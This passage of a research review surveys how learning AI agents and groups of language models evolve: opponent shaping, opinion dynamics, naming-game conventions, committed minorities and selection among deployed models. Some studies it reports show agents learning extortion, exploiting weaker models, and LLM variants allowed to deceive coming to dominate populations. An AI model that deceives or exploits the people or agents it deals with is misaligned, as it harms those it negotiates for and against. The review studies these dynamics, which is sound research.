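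Weis and colleagues broke the process into steps and tested each one over ten random seeds. They first trained an agent only against the fixed strategies, and it learned to identify its opponent during the game and switch to the best reply. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means rewarding an opponent just enough to make cooperation worthwhile but keeping the larger share. Finally, they trained two extorting agents against each other. Each one's attempts to extort pushed the other towards cooperating, and both became more cooperative within games and during training.

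Agents that trained only against another learner ended in mutual defection. Agents that were told their opponent's identity at the start of each game did too, apparently because they no longer had to infer it from the opponent's behaviour. If this also holds in larger systems, a rule requiring agents to identify themselves could remove one route to cooperation, although it might help in other ways.

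Training against varied opponents doesn't always prevent greedy play. When Piche and colleagues set β to zero, their language models became greedy even though they also faced older copies of themselves. Those copies were probably too similar to one another for an agent to need to work out which one it was facing. But the two experiments also differ in model, game length and training method, so a direct test would have to train language models against a wide range of fixed strategies.

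### Learning awareness in a population of 200,000

All of these experiments involve pairs. Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame simulated 200,000 learners that met a new random partner in every round (*Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, 2024; published in 2026 as *Sociodynamics of Reinforcement Learning*). These simple softmax learners use either independent policy gradient or the full form of LOLA, which keeps the term that Foerster and colleagues dropped.

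In the stag hunt, a player who hunts hare gets 1, and a player who hunts stag gets more than 1 if the other player does too and nothing otherwise. A population of independent learners that started near 50 percent stag ended up hunting hare, while a population of LOLA learners ended up hunting stag. In a mixed population, having enough LOLA learners also shifted the independent learners towards stag.

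If two identical learners both start with a 50 percent chance of hunting stag, the update formula implies that independent learners move towards stag only if its payoff is above 2. At the learning rate used in the study, LOLA lowers this threshold to about 1.7, because it takes into account that hunting stag more often makes the partner more likely to learn to do the same.

The results differed in Hawk-Dove, a version of Chicken in which doves give way and hawks don't. When a single pair of LOLA learners trained together, both learned to play hawk 70 percent of the time, which gave them a lower payoff than the equilibrium. This is the arrogance described above, with each agent predicting that the other will back down. In the large population, under both learning rules, some agents almost always played hawk and the rest almost always played dove, and average behaviour reached the equilibrium.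 Learning awareness delayed this cooperative outcome, with LOLA populations taking longer to settle.

In rock-paper-scissors, independent learners split into three groups, each of which played one action almost exclusively. The LOLA population quickly converged on the equilibrium, where every agent mixes all three actions.

The simulations leave out reciprocity, which largely determined the results in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because each agent meets a random partner once and can't reward or punish it later. Bouteiller and colleagues point out that this random matching explains why average behaviour came so close to equilibrium. If Hawk-Dove partners stayed together, each pair would settle into one hawk and one dove, and the population average would be different.

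### Whether reasoning can replace training

A shaping method may be of little use if every company has to adopt it. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, argues that rival developers won't all agree to the same procedure, and that special training is unnecessary because capable models can already infer what an opponent is doing and plan a response. Kang proves that, under certain assumptions, agents with these two abilities eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

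The proof treats the opponent's strategy as a fixed rule that maps every possible history to an action. An opponent that learns during the game still follows such a rule, because the way it learns is part of the rule. An agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' theorem will eventually predict future play accurately, provided it never ruled out what actually happens. If every agent predicts accurately and chooses a nearly optimal plan against its prediction, no agent can gain much by deviating, so play is close to an equilibrium.

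Language models don't reliably choose the best action given everything they believe, so Kang assumes that a model picks one hypothesis about its opponent at random, in proportion to how likely it considers each one, and plans the best response to that hypothesis. Compared with choosing the best action given all its beliefs, the model loses at most a share of the payoff range equal to the probability that two such picks would differ. If it gives two hypotheses probabilities of 90 and 10 percent, the loss is at most 18 percent of the range, and this limit approaches zero as the model becomes certain of one hypothesis with more evidence.

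The theorem excludes games in which every player would earn less than its floor if it announced a single action and faced the best reply. It therefore doesn't apply to matching pennies or rock-paper-scissors, the games in which learners are best known for circling.

A more demanding assumption is that each agent considers a finite list of opponent strategies that includes the opponent's real one, and that play eventually reveals which it is, apart from differences that don't affect the agent's plans. But if both agents follow Kang's procedure, each one's real strategy is a process of inferring and replanning rather than a simple rule such as tit-for-tat, and that process has to match something on the other's list. This is plausible for two copies of one model with the same list, much less plausible for agents from different companies, and less plausible still for a model that is being retrained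 between games, as in the experiments of Piche and of Garcia Segura and their colleagues.

Kang tested the argument on Qwen 3.5 27B by having two copies of the model play five repeated games, 20 times each. One version chose actions directly with its reasoning switched off, and another predicted the opponent's next move and responded to it. A third followed the procedure in the proof. It picked a likely opponent strategy from a menu, then compared several plans by simulating play against that strategy.

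The broad measure counted any equilibrium action in rounds 190 to 200 as a success. All three versions scored 100 percent on it in every game, except that the direct version scored zero in a game about selling goods of uncertain quality. But this measure counts mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma as a success, so the greedy agents that Piche and colleagues trained would also pass.

Kang then measured how often the agents followed a particular cooperative pattern. The version of the model that compared plans did so at least 99.5 percent of the time in every game, and the other two never did. But the prompt had described the pattern and told each agent to expect its opponent to follow it. The experiment therefore shows that the planning procedure can carry out a cooperative equilibrium that somebody has already selected, but not that agents would find one themselves. When the agents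 also had to learn their payoffs from noisy rewards, the planning version followed the pattern 73 to 79 percent of the time, and the others at most 15 percent.

The exploitation of GPT-OSS-120B gives reason to doubt the assumed abilities. Both hands were revealed after every round, so the model had the evidence to detect its opponent's tricks, yet the opponent kept learning to exploit it more profitably during training. Ten rounds may be too few for a result about the long run, and a higher reasoning effort might have helped the model.

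Kang's theorem and the greedy drift are compatible, because repeated games have many equilibria and mutual defection is one of them. Reasoning could make agents' behaviour stable without making it cooperative. Kang's practical objection to universal training is stronger, but the test with the frozen Advantage Alignment agent partly addresses it. In that test, only one of the two agents had the special training, and the other learned to cooperate because cooperating earned it more.

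## Groups of language models that exchange messages

Language models that exchange messages adapt in the same way as the pricing agents with notes did. Their weights stay fixed, but each prompt contains new text. If that text is deleted, an agent returns to its original behaviour.

Such adaptation counts as learning if the text contains results and the agent's choices depend on them. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, tested which simple rule best describes agents' choices. Their agents scored 100 points for picking the same letter as a partner, lost 50 for picking a different one, and saw a record of their last few rounds. Fictitious play, which predicts a partner's next choice from recent ones, fitted the agents' choices better than a rule that repeats whatever has scored best.

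In other experiments, the agents receive no payoffs and only read one another's opinions, which is closer to social influence than to learning from results. The same analysis still applies because it needs only a rule that maps the group's current state to its next one.

### A rule borrowed from magnets

*Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a rule in about 10,000 simulated groups, usually of 32 agents. All agents in a group ran on the same model, either GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 3n, Qwen 3.5 9B or Llama 3.1 8B. Each group discussed one question with two possible answers, either a competition mathematics problem or a political statement to agree or disagree with. For political statements, each agent had a different persona, such as a liberal man in his thirties from the western US. For mathematics, each agent saw a different solved problem.

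A network of friendly and unfriendly links determined who wrote to whom. In each of eight rounds, every agent read its neighbours' latest two-sentence messages, gave its opinion and wrote a new message. The prompt grouped the messages by whether the agent tends to agree or disagree with their source. It did not include earlier rounds.

The rule comes from the Ising model, which physicists devised to explain magnets. Each atom in a magnet points up or down and tends to line up with its neighbours, while heat disturbs it at random. Write an agent's opinion as +1 or −1. The probability that its next opinion is +1 is 1/(1 + exp(−h/T)), where

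h = F · (sum of friendly neighbours' opinions) + U · (sum of unfriendly neighbours' opinions) + g.

The bias g is the agent's own leaning, which El and colleagues estimate from its persona and the wording of the question. The first two terms represent social pressure. F and U are the weights of a friendly and an unfriendly neighbour, and a negative U moves the agent away from the unfriendly neighbour's opinion. Raising the temperature T, which is 1 in the fitted rule, makes choices more random, as in softmax exploration.

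For GPT-4o-mini on political statements, F is 3.00 and U is −0.47. Suppose an agent disagrees with a statement and has a bias of −1, so without neighbours it would agree 27 percent of the time. Two of its friendly neighbours agree and one disagrees, which adds a net 3.00. Its one unfriendly neighbour agrees, which subtracts 0.47. This gives h = 1.53, so the agent has an 82 percent chance of switching to agreeing. If the unfriendly neighbour disagreed instead, the chance would be 92 percent. At a temperature of 3, the 82 percent would fall to 62 percent.

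When agents revise one at a time, this rule resembles learning in a potential game, because each revision tends to lower the total social pressure in the group. In the main experiments, all agents revise at once, which can keep their opinions changing. For example, two friends with opposite opinions, no bias and no other neighbours would swap opinions in about 91 percent of rounds. This may partly explain why agents that changed sides at least three times were the second most common kind, after those that never changed.

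Across the four models and two kinds of question, F ranged from 0.99 to 3.03 and U from −0.47 to 0.73. U was clearly positive in six of the eight cases, so agents usually moved towards the opinions of sources they had been told they tended to disagree with. A lasting split requires either hostile links that push the two camps apart or strong opposing biases. Most groups began with weakly held opinions and moved towards consensus.

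El and colleagues also simulated the fitted rule at different temperatures. At high temperatures the average opinion stays near zero, and at low temperatures the group settles into an ordered state. The fitted temperature was below the transition for every model and both kinds of question, which is consistent with the growth in conviction. However, this test did not change the temperature of the language models themselves.

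### How well the rule forecasts

El and colleagues fitted the rule to half the questions and tested it on the other half, using networks that were not part of the fitting. Agents rarely change their minds, so a forecast of "no change" would usually be right. The researchers therefore scored changes and non-changes separately for each of the two answers and averaged the four scores. On this measure, always forecasting "no change" for the next round scores 50 percent. The table compares the full rule with one that uses each agent's bias and the group's average opinion but not the links between agents.

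| | Next round, full rule | Next round, group average | Up to eight rounds ahead, full rule | Up to eight rounds ahead, group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, politics | 86.3 | 59.2 | 77.2 | 57.2 |
| Gemma 3n, politics | 75.1 | 67.9 | 66.8 | 65.8 |
| Qwen 3.5, politics | 78.8 | 65.6 | 69.2 | 65.5 |
| Llama 3.1, politics | 80.8 | 53.6 | 69.5 | 57.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, maths | 85.0 | 65.3 | 65.9 | 55.5 |
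| Gemma 3n, maths | 80.8 | 72.7 | 68.4 | 68.3 |
| Qwen 3.5, maths | 85.2 | 73.4 | 64.2 | 61.1 |
| Llama 3.1, maths | 76.4 | 64.5 | 60.8 | 60.5 |

Knowing the network greatly improves predictions of the next round. When forecasts use only the opening opinions, it improves them for GPT-4o-mini and Llama on politics, but barely does so for Gemma or for Llama on mathematics. Some of the advantage comes from instructions in the prompt about which messages agents should favour.

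The rule transferred well to network layouts that were not used to fit it. With GPT-4o-mini, it predicted the next round with 85 to 98 percent accuracy on grids and other new layouts.

No rule could predict every group's outcome, because repeated runs with the same agents, question and network often ended differently. The mix of outcomes is easier to predict. The simulated shares of groups that kept, lost or reversed their majority were off by about 3 percentage points on average for mathematics questions and 5 for politics questions.

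### Better answers and a drift to the right

Discussion helped on mathematics. With all four models, groups switched from a wrong majority answer to the right one more often than the reverse. El and colleagues refitted the rule with separate weights for neighbours that were currently right and those that were wrong. A friendly neighbour with the right answer had 11 to 17 percent more influence than one with the wrong answer.

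The prompt told agents to give a gut answer without working through the problem, but each message had to include a reason. Reading those reasons may have made up for some of the reasoning the agents weren't allowed to do. The experiment shows that discussion improves snap judgements, but not that a group beats a single agent that is allowed to reason.

The share of groups with a right-leaning majority rose during discussion from 75 to 96 percent with Gemma, from 52 to 67 percent with Qwen and from 30 to 37 percent with GPT-4o-mini. With Llama it stayed near 53 percent. Groups using GPT-4o-mini mostly began on the left and still moved right, so discussion did not simply amplify the initial leaning. The test used only twelve statements, half of them left-leaning, chosen from those on which the agents' answers varied most. The result is good evidence that discussion can shift a group's politics,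 but weak evidence that language models in general drift to the right.

With only two answers to choose from, agents can't compromise or propose something new. The rule also doesn't account for the content of messages, so a strong argument counts the same as a weak one. And because agents see only the latest messages, they can't learn over time which neighbours are reliable. The small size of the models matters less than it might seem. In groups of 64 split equally between GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents, the refitted rule predicted the next round with 80 to 82 percent accuracy and the longer run with 67 to 70 percent.

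### When everyone sees everyone

If every agent sees all the others' opinions, one number describes the whole group. Call it m, the share holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, from immigration policy to cats and dogs. They found that the probability of choosing the first opinion nearly always follows

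P = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))],

where β is the strength of conformity and h is now the bias. This is the same S-shaped curve as before. The group is at rest when m = tanh(β(m + h)).

With β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent that sees an even split picks the preferred opinion 69 percent of the time, and a group that starts evenly split ends up almost unanimous for it. But the equation has a second stable solution, in which 94 percent hold the opinion that the agents like less. A group ends up there if initial support for the preferred opinion is below about 29 percent, because conformity then outweighs the agents' own preference.

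The second solution exists only if β is above 1 and the bias is smaller than

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β).

The limit is 0.27 for β = 2 and 0.43 for β = 3, so agents that conform more strongly can get stuck on the less-liked opinion even when the preference for the other is stronger. More than 60 percent of the opinion pairs fell within the limit for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30 percent for GPT-5 mini. When De Marzo and colleagues started groups with a large majority for the less-liked opinion, this limit correctly separated the groups that kept that opinion from those that returned to the preferred one.

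These stuck states are "misaligned" only in the sense that the group holds the opposite of what it would choose from an even start. The prompt gave agents almost no information except a list of others' opinions. Agents with a task, or with reasons to weigh, might conform less.

Stubborn agents, which never change their opinion, can push a group across the boundary. In one test with Gemma, 50 ordinary agents favoured gender self-identification over biological sex classification. The group switched after 35 stubborn agents joined on the other side, and it did not switch back when the stubborn agents left. This is the same hysteresis as in the collapse game. The ordinary agents don't remember even their own last opinion, so the past affects them only through what the others currently believe. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

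The equation also gives the number of stubborn agents needed to change a group's opinion. For β = 2, h = 0.2 and 50 ordinary agents, it takes about 20 stubborn agents to turn the group away from the preferred opinion, but only two or three to bring it back if it is stuck on the other one. Observed thresholds clustered around the predicted ones, and in some cases fewer than one stubborn agent per ten ordinary ones was enough. Since agents respond to the opinions they see, a few accounts that post a lot could have the same effect as a larger number of agents.

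### How a group settles on a name

Language models can also develop conventions when each agent sees only its own encounters. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) uses the naming game, a standard model of how a group comes to share a word. In each encounter, two randomly chosen agents each pick a name from a list of ten letters. Each gains 100 points if the names match and loses 50 if they don't. Each agent sees its last five encounters, and the prompt doesn't mention that the agent belongs to a group.

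Groups of 24 agents settled on a shared name with all four models tested: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters. Groups of up to 200 also agreed. At first most encounters failed, and agents tended to adopt the name their partner had just used. One name got ahead by chance, and as more agents met it and succeeded with it, it spread until it displaced the rest.

Groups settled on some names far more often than others, even with models that showed no preference in their first choice. To find out why, Flint Ashery and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 only two names, Q and M, and measured its choices after different histories.

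| What the agent remembers | Probability of choosing M |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8% |
| Chose Q, partner chose M | 95.1% |
| Chose M, partner chose Q | 0.5% |
| Failed twice, latest partner chose M | 84.8% |
| Failed twice, latest partner chose Q | 54.9% |

An agent that treated the two names alike would choose M about 15 percent of the time in the last case, the complement of 85 percent, but the actual agent chooses M more than half the time. Averaged over the likely histories, the probability of choosing M is 49 percent in the second encounter and 56 percent in the third. More agents then meet partners who choose M, so the imbalance grows.

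The group shows collective bias, meaning that it favours a name even though its members do not favour it when tested individually without a history. The bias is already present in how a single agent responds to two failures, so an evaluator could find it by giving one agent that history, without running a group.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, did this systematically. With two names and a memory of five encounters, an agent can have only 1,365 different histories. They measured the model's choice probabilities for every one, which gives the complete learning rule as a table. Let xₖ be the share of agents with history k. For a very large group, the rule gives

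dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j),

where Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with history i has history k after meeting an agent with history j. An analyst can use this equation to find the resting points, test their stability and compare their basins, as with any simple learner. That is possible only because the game is so small: the number of histories roughly quadruples with each extra encounter remembered.

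Discussion amplified some individual preferences and reversed others. When Llama 3.1 agents had to agree on either "straight" or "gay", individual agents initially preferred "straight", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The group's choice also depended on the model. Given "her" and "his", groups using Qwen and Phi-4 settled on "her" and those using GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his", although the individual agents had nearly identical preferences.

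Larger groups were more predictable because chance matters less in them. In one case with GPT-4o, the favoured word won 63 percent of runs in the smallest groups shown and every run in the largest. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A safety test on a small group could therefore show a mixture of outcomes even if a large deployment would always produce the same one. For two word pairs, large Llama groups never agreed on a word.

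### How large a minority can overturn a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents, which always used the other name, to groups that had already agreed on one. In similar experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25 percent was enough to change the convention. With language models, the share needed ranged from 2 percent (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 percent. Overturning the favoured name took more committed agents than overturning the less favoured one, as in the calculation with stubborn agents. Llama 3.1 groups that started with agreement on the less favoured name abandoned it without any committed agents.

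Differences in method may explain part of the range. The model with the 2 percent result played in larger groups and remembered three encounters instead of five, and the criterion for a change also differed. Even so, the human figure of 25 percent is a poor guide to groups of language models.

### Are the models repeating experiments they have read about?

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object that research on conventions is probably in the models' training data. A model that recognises the experiment could reproduce the known result. Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models and asked what it resembled, what to do after a success and how it would end. Most models recognised it as a coordination game and advised repeating a successful choice, and many predicted that play would settle on one choice. Barrie and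 Törnberg also argue that agreement is trivial because the simulation code makes agents keep only the last successful name.

*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) defends that rule as a standard part of the naming game. Later experiments are a better answer to the objection, because the agents studied by Flint and colleagues and by Mehdizadeh and Hilbert forget only their oldest encounter and still form conventions.

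In response to the objection about training data, the reply points out that the models consistently thought they were facing one partner. With one partner, it would be sensible to stick forever with the first name that worked, but this strategy would prevent a whole group from agreeing. An agent that knew such games converge would still not know which of ten equivalent letters should win. The reply also cites the groups that abandoned an established name, the success of committed minorities and the differences in bias between models.

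Barrie and Törnberg's interviews show that models can identify the kind of game they are playing, but not that this determines their choices. A model could also derive the advice to repeat a success from the payoffs in the prompt. The reply's best evidence is the collective bias, since nothing in the literature on naming games would lead a model to treat Q and M differently after two failures. The minority experiments are weaker evidence, because an agent that keeps meeting a new name has an ordinary reason to adopt it, and published work already reports that minorities can tip a group.

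Neither side's evidence shows where the models' habit of repeating successes and copying partners comes from, though human writing is a likely source. The source matters a great deal to anyone using these groups as a stand-in for human society, but much less for predicting the groups themselves, because a measured learning rule gives the same forecast whatever its origin. Barrie and Törnberg suggest testing models on a completely new game, but acknowledge that it would be hard to invent one that is also scientifically interesting.

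### Who is connected to whom, and how much they remember

In the naming experiments so far, any two agents could meet. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert instead placed 16 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash in eight fixed networks, in which each agent had three neighbours. Four networks were decentralised, with short paths between any two agents. The other four, which they call centralised, had longer paths and mostly consisted of tight clusters joined by a few bridges. The agents chose among ten letters and remembered their last 2, 5 or 10 encounters. The table gives averages over 72 runs for each combination. A round is a single encounter.

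| | Rounds until the number of names stopped falling | Encounters that succeeded at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised, memory of 2 | 419 | 99.6% |
| Decentralised, memory of 10 | 615 | 85.2% |
| Centralised, memory of 2 | 926 | 94.2% |
| Centralised, memory of 10 | 190 | 89.1% |

Longer memory made decentralised networks settle more slowly and centralised ones settle faster. In the centralised networks, each cluster quickly settled on its own letter, but the group as a whole stayed divided. Longer memory left more letters in use in both kinds of network, and centralised networks always kept more of them than decentralised ones.

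Fictitious play suggests why. An agent expects 150b − 50 points from choosing a letter that a share b of its remembered partners chose. Suppose seven partners chose M and the latest three chose Q. An agent that remembers all ten expects 55 points from M and −5 from Q, so it stays with M. An agent that remembers only the last two expects 100 from Q and switches. Forgetting helps a new convention spread through a well-connected group. In the road game, where drivers want to avoid one another rather than match, forgetting made learning unstable at lower traffic.

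The agents that linked separate clusters did worst, because their neighbours used different letters. Longer memories added to the problem by preserving more of the conflicting encounters. A designer who wants the whole group to agree should therefore prefer short memories and a well-mixed network. Longer memories and a more clustered network are better for preserving several opinions.

These results come from one model. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini 240 of the decisions it had faced, and they made the same choice about 95 percent of the time. That is encouraging, but groups of those models could still reach a different outcome. In the game with Q and M, a difference in how agents reacted to a few histories was enough to decide which name won.

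## Populations in which more successful language models spread

A population of agents can change even if no agent learns, because users and firms drop agents that do badly and copy those that do well. To forecast these changes, researchers use the same method Garrido-Merchán describes for saved copies of trained agents. They record the average payoffs for every pairing of models in a table, including each model against itself, and apply the replicator equation to the models' shares of users.

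### A leader that loses

This invented table gives the payoffs of two models that negotiate for their users.

| | Against A | Against B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A earns | 4 | 0 |
| Model B earns | 3 | 2 |

Suppose A starts with 60 percent of users. It earns 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.4 on average, while B earns 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6, so some users switch to B. A then meets fewer copies of itself, and the payoff gap widens. If each period multiplies a model's share by exp(0.1 × payoff) and rescales the shares to add up to one, A loses its majority after 13 periods and drops below 10 percent after 35. Users end up earning 2 each, down from an average of 2.48 at the start and half of what they would earn if everyone used A. If A had started with more than two thirds of users, it would have spread until nearly everyone used it.

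With two models, the one that earns more at the start never falls behind. With three or more, the model that earns the most at the start can fall behind, because its early earnings may come from opponents that later disappear.

### CoopEval

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) applied this method to six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played four social dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player game of contributing to a common pool, the trust game, and the traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. Both earn 5 if they name 5, but a seller that names 4 against 5 earns 6 and leaves the other with 2. Sellers have the same incentive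 to undercut each other at each lower price, until both name 2.

Each model had instructions to maximise its own points. All the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned before answering. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in three of the games. Selection lowered the already low payoffs because it removed GPT-4o, the only model the others could exploit.

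The researchers then added mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile. Under repetition, the same players meet again and see their last three rounds. Under reputation, partners change every round, but each player sees its partner's record. Under mediation, players can let a mediator decide for them according to a published plan, such as cooperating only if everyone delegates. Under contracts, players agree on payments that depend on what each one does. The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them.

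The table shows average payoffs over the four games, on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 100 (everyone cooperates). Selection ran for 1,000 steps under the same rule as in the invented example.

| | Six models with equal shares | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 7 | 2 |
| Repetition | 59 | 99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 32 | Not tested |
| Reputation, with records of the partner's partners | 23 | Not tested |
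| Mediation | 70 | 100 |
| Contracts | 80 | 100 |

Selection raised cooperation because models that used the mechanisms badly earned less and lost users. GPT-4o, for example, sometimes identified the best action but still chose at random to stay unpredictable. The selection analysis couldn't include reputation because its payoffs depend on a long sequence of different partners, so they don't fit into a table of pairings.

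Early payoff rankings can be misleading. In one run of the common-pool game with contracts, Qwen3-30B earned the second-highest payoff when all six models had equal shares, but the second-lowest against the population that selection produced.

The populations always started with equal shares of each model, and the near-perfect scores after selection depend on that starting point. Tewolde and colleagues prove that each mechanism can support full cooperation in equilibrium, but universal defection is also an equilibrium. A population that started with mostly uncooperative models could therefore end up at universal defection, just as the users of A and B ended up with the worse model. The forecast also leaves out new models. A new model that exploited the survivors could reverse the result, and an analyst would have to measure its payoffs against all of them to find out.

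### Earlier tournaments

Vallinder and Hughes (2024) ran one of the first experiments of this kind in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. Twelve agents, all using the same model, took turns giving resources to changing partners, who received twice what the donor gave up. The richer half survived to the next generation, and newcomers wrote their strategies after reading the survivors'. Over ten generations, groups using Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned the most, followed by those using Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. When agents could also punish others by giving up some of their own resources, only the Claude groups made good use of the option.

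Those strategies might have changed even without selection, because a model that repeatedly rewrites advice may push it in one direction. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) raises this problem and adds a control condition in which success does not affect survival.

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) made models from different companies compete with each other and with ten classic strategies, such as tit-for-tat, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. After each of five phases, they multiplied the number of agents using each strategy by the square of its score relative to the average, so a strategy that scored 20 percent above average grew by 44 percent. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this greatly lowered their scores. In one tournament, Gemini eliminated the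 OpenAI agent and all but one of its other rivals. But each tournament ran only once, with 24 agents, so one unlucky phase could permanently eliminate a strategy.

The ranking of companies' models changes between experiments. OpenAI's model did worst in the giving game, partly because its agents became less trusting. Yet Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) found GPT-5.4 Mini the most cooperative of four newer models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The games and model versions both differ, so we can't tell which explains the change, but a company's name is a poor basis for predicting how its models will behave.

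### Selection among instructions

Users can copy one another's instructions as well as models. Zúñiga Bolívar repeated a 2025 experiment by Willis and colleagues in which each model writes 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. Populations of 12 agents then evolve by a Moran process, in which copies of successful agents replace others one at a time until only one of the three attitudes remains. The table gives the share of 500 runs that ended with only aggressive agents, across 12 combinations of model and prompt.

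| Starting population | Expected by chance | Without errors | With 10 percent of moves reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third aggressive | 33% | 2–27% | 14–40% |
| Two thirds aggressive | 67% | 12–65% | 52–77% |

Aggressive strategies did worse than chance when agents made no errors, even when they started as a large majority. Errors removed much of this disadvantage, probably because a single reversed move can set off retaliation between cooperators. Asking the models to criticise and rewrite their strategies also narrowed the gap between aggressive and cooperative payoffs for all four models.

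Agents might cooperate more reliably if they could read each other's plans. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this with the model Kimi-K2, which wrote programs that could read the opponent's code before playing. One version of the agent was told to maximise its payoff, a second was told to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third could deceive where that helped. The researchers measured the payoffs for each pairing over ten runs, then used the replicator equation to model how the three versions' shares of a population would change.

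In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the population could end up all cooperative or all deceptive, depending on the starting shares. In the Coin Game, players move around a grid collecting coins, and a player loses 2 points when the other player takes a coin of their colour. There, the plain payoff maximisers took over whatever the starting mix. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation did better in the first game because tit-for-tat is easy to program, whereas the Coin Game also requires planning movements. Readable code was therefore not enough to protect cooperation. After the first round, the programs mostly stopped analysing the code and relied on past results instead.

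### Cooperation that does not follow the incentives

Evolutionary models can also be used to predict how agents will respond when incentives change. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham et al., 2026) tests whether language models respond as these models predict. In the game it uses, six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, everyone loses their remaining units with probability p. Splitting the target equally leaves each player with 20 units, while contributing nothing leaves each with an average of 40(1 − p). The group should therefore contribute nothing when p is below one half and exactly 120 when it is above.

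Five models played against copies of themselves at 11 levels of risk. At every risk above zero, GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed close to an equal share. Grok 4.20 contributed far too much. All except GPT-5.6 Luna contributed even at zero risk, when contributing only loses money. Replacing wording in the original prompt such as the group "must" reach its target with neutral phrases made little difference. The original prompt also didn't include the players' goal, and telling the agents that only their own payoff mattered greatly reduced the waste in all of these models except Grok 4.20. Even then, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and an equal share at high risk.

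The models responded to their partners. In games with scripted partners who always contributed the same amount, the type of partner explained 69 to 92 percent of the variation in four models' contributions, while risk explained at most 5 percent. They still played optimally in only 186 of 1,000 games with scripted partners, and in all of those the best choice was an equal share.

When Huynh and colleagues applied selection to the five models, the winner depended on population size. Suppose five players contribute 20 and a sixth contributes 18, so the pool misses its target by 2. At p = 0.9, the sixth player keeps 2.2 units on average and the others keep 2.0. Everyone would have kept 20 if the sixth had also contributed 20, so it is worse off for contributing less but still earns more than the others in its group. In a population of six, selection therefore favoured Qwen3-235B, which usually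 contributed nothing in the last round. At p = 0.9, the favoured models reached the target 47 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for a model picked at random. In a population of 30 with randomly drawn groups, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk, because free-riders also had to compete with members of successful groups.

### Larger numbers, different behaviour

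Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, multiplied all the penalties in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. This leaves the best choices the same, and under the replicator equation it affects only how fast the population changes.

They compared the models in a finite population whose agents imitate one another, where the scale of the payoffs does matter. An agent copies another with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)), where Δ is how much more the other earns and β is the strength of selection. With β = 0.1 and a payoff difference of 1, the probability is 52.5 percent. Multiplying the payoffs by 100 raises it to almost 100 percent. As the payoffs are scaled up, imitation becomes less random and unconditional defectors increasingly take over.

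Over 10,000 games in five languages, the language models' play, by contrast, resembled unconditional defection less often as the penalties grew. GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok 4.20 account for most of this trend, and the other models followed different patterns. Grok's cooperation rate ranged from 27 to 91 percent across the penalty scales. When every penalty was at most 1, all five models cooperated more after being told to be selfish than after being told to be cooperative.

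Han and colleagues caution that their baseline describes selection among rules, while each of their agents ran on a fixed model. The mismatch therefore counts against using evolutionary theory to predict what a single model will do when the stakes rise, but it doesn't refute the theory itself. It also makes payoff tables less reliable, because a table measured in points may not hold for the same game played for thousands of dollars.

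The models' fixed habits help selection forecasts in one respect, because a payoff table stays accurate only while the models in it keep behaving the same way. But if habits are this rigid, a regulator who raises the penalty for defection may see little change until users switch to other models.

### One equation, two processes

The replicator equation describes both a single learning agent's action probabilities and the share of users who have each model, because actions or models that earn more than average become more common. The 2026 paper *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* distinguishes training, which changes one model, from selection, in which people copy, deploy or abandon finished models.

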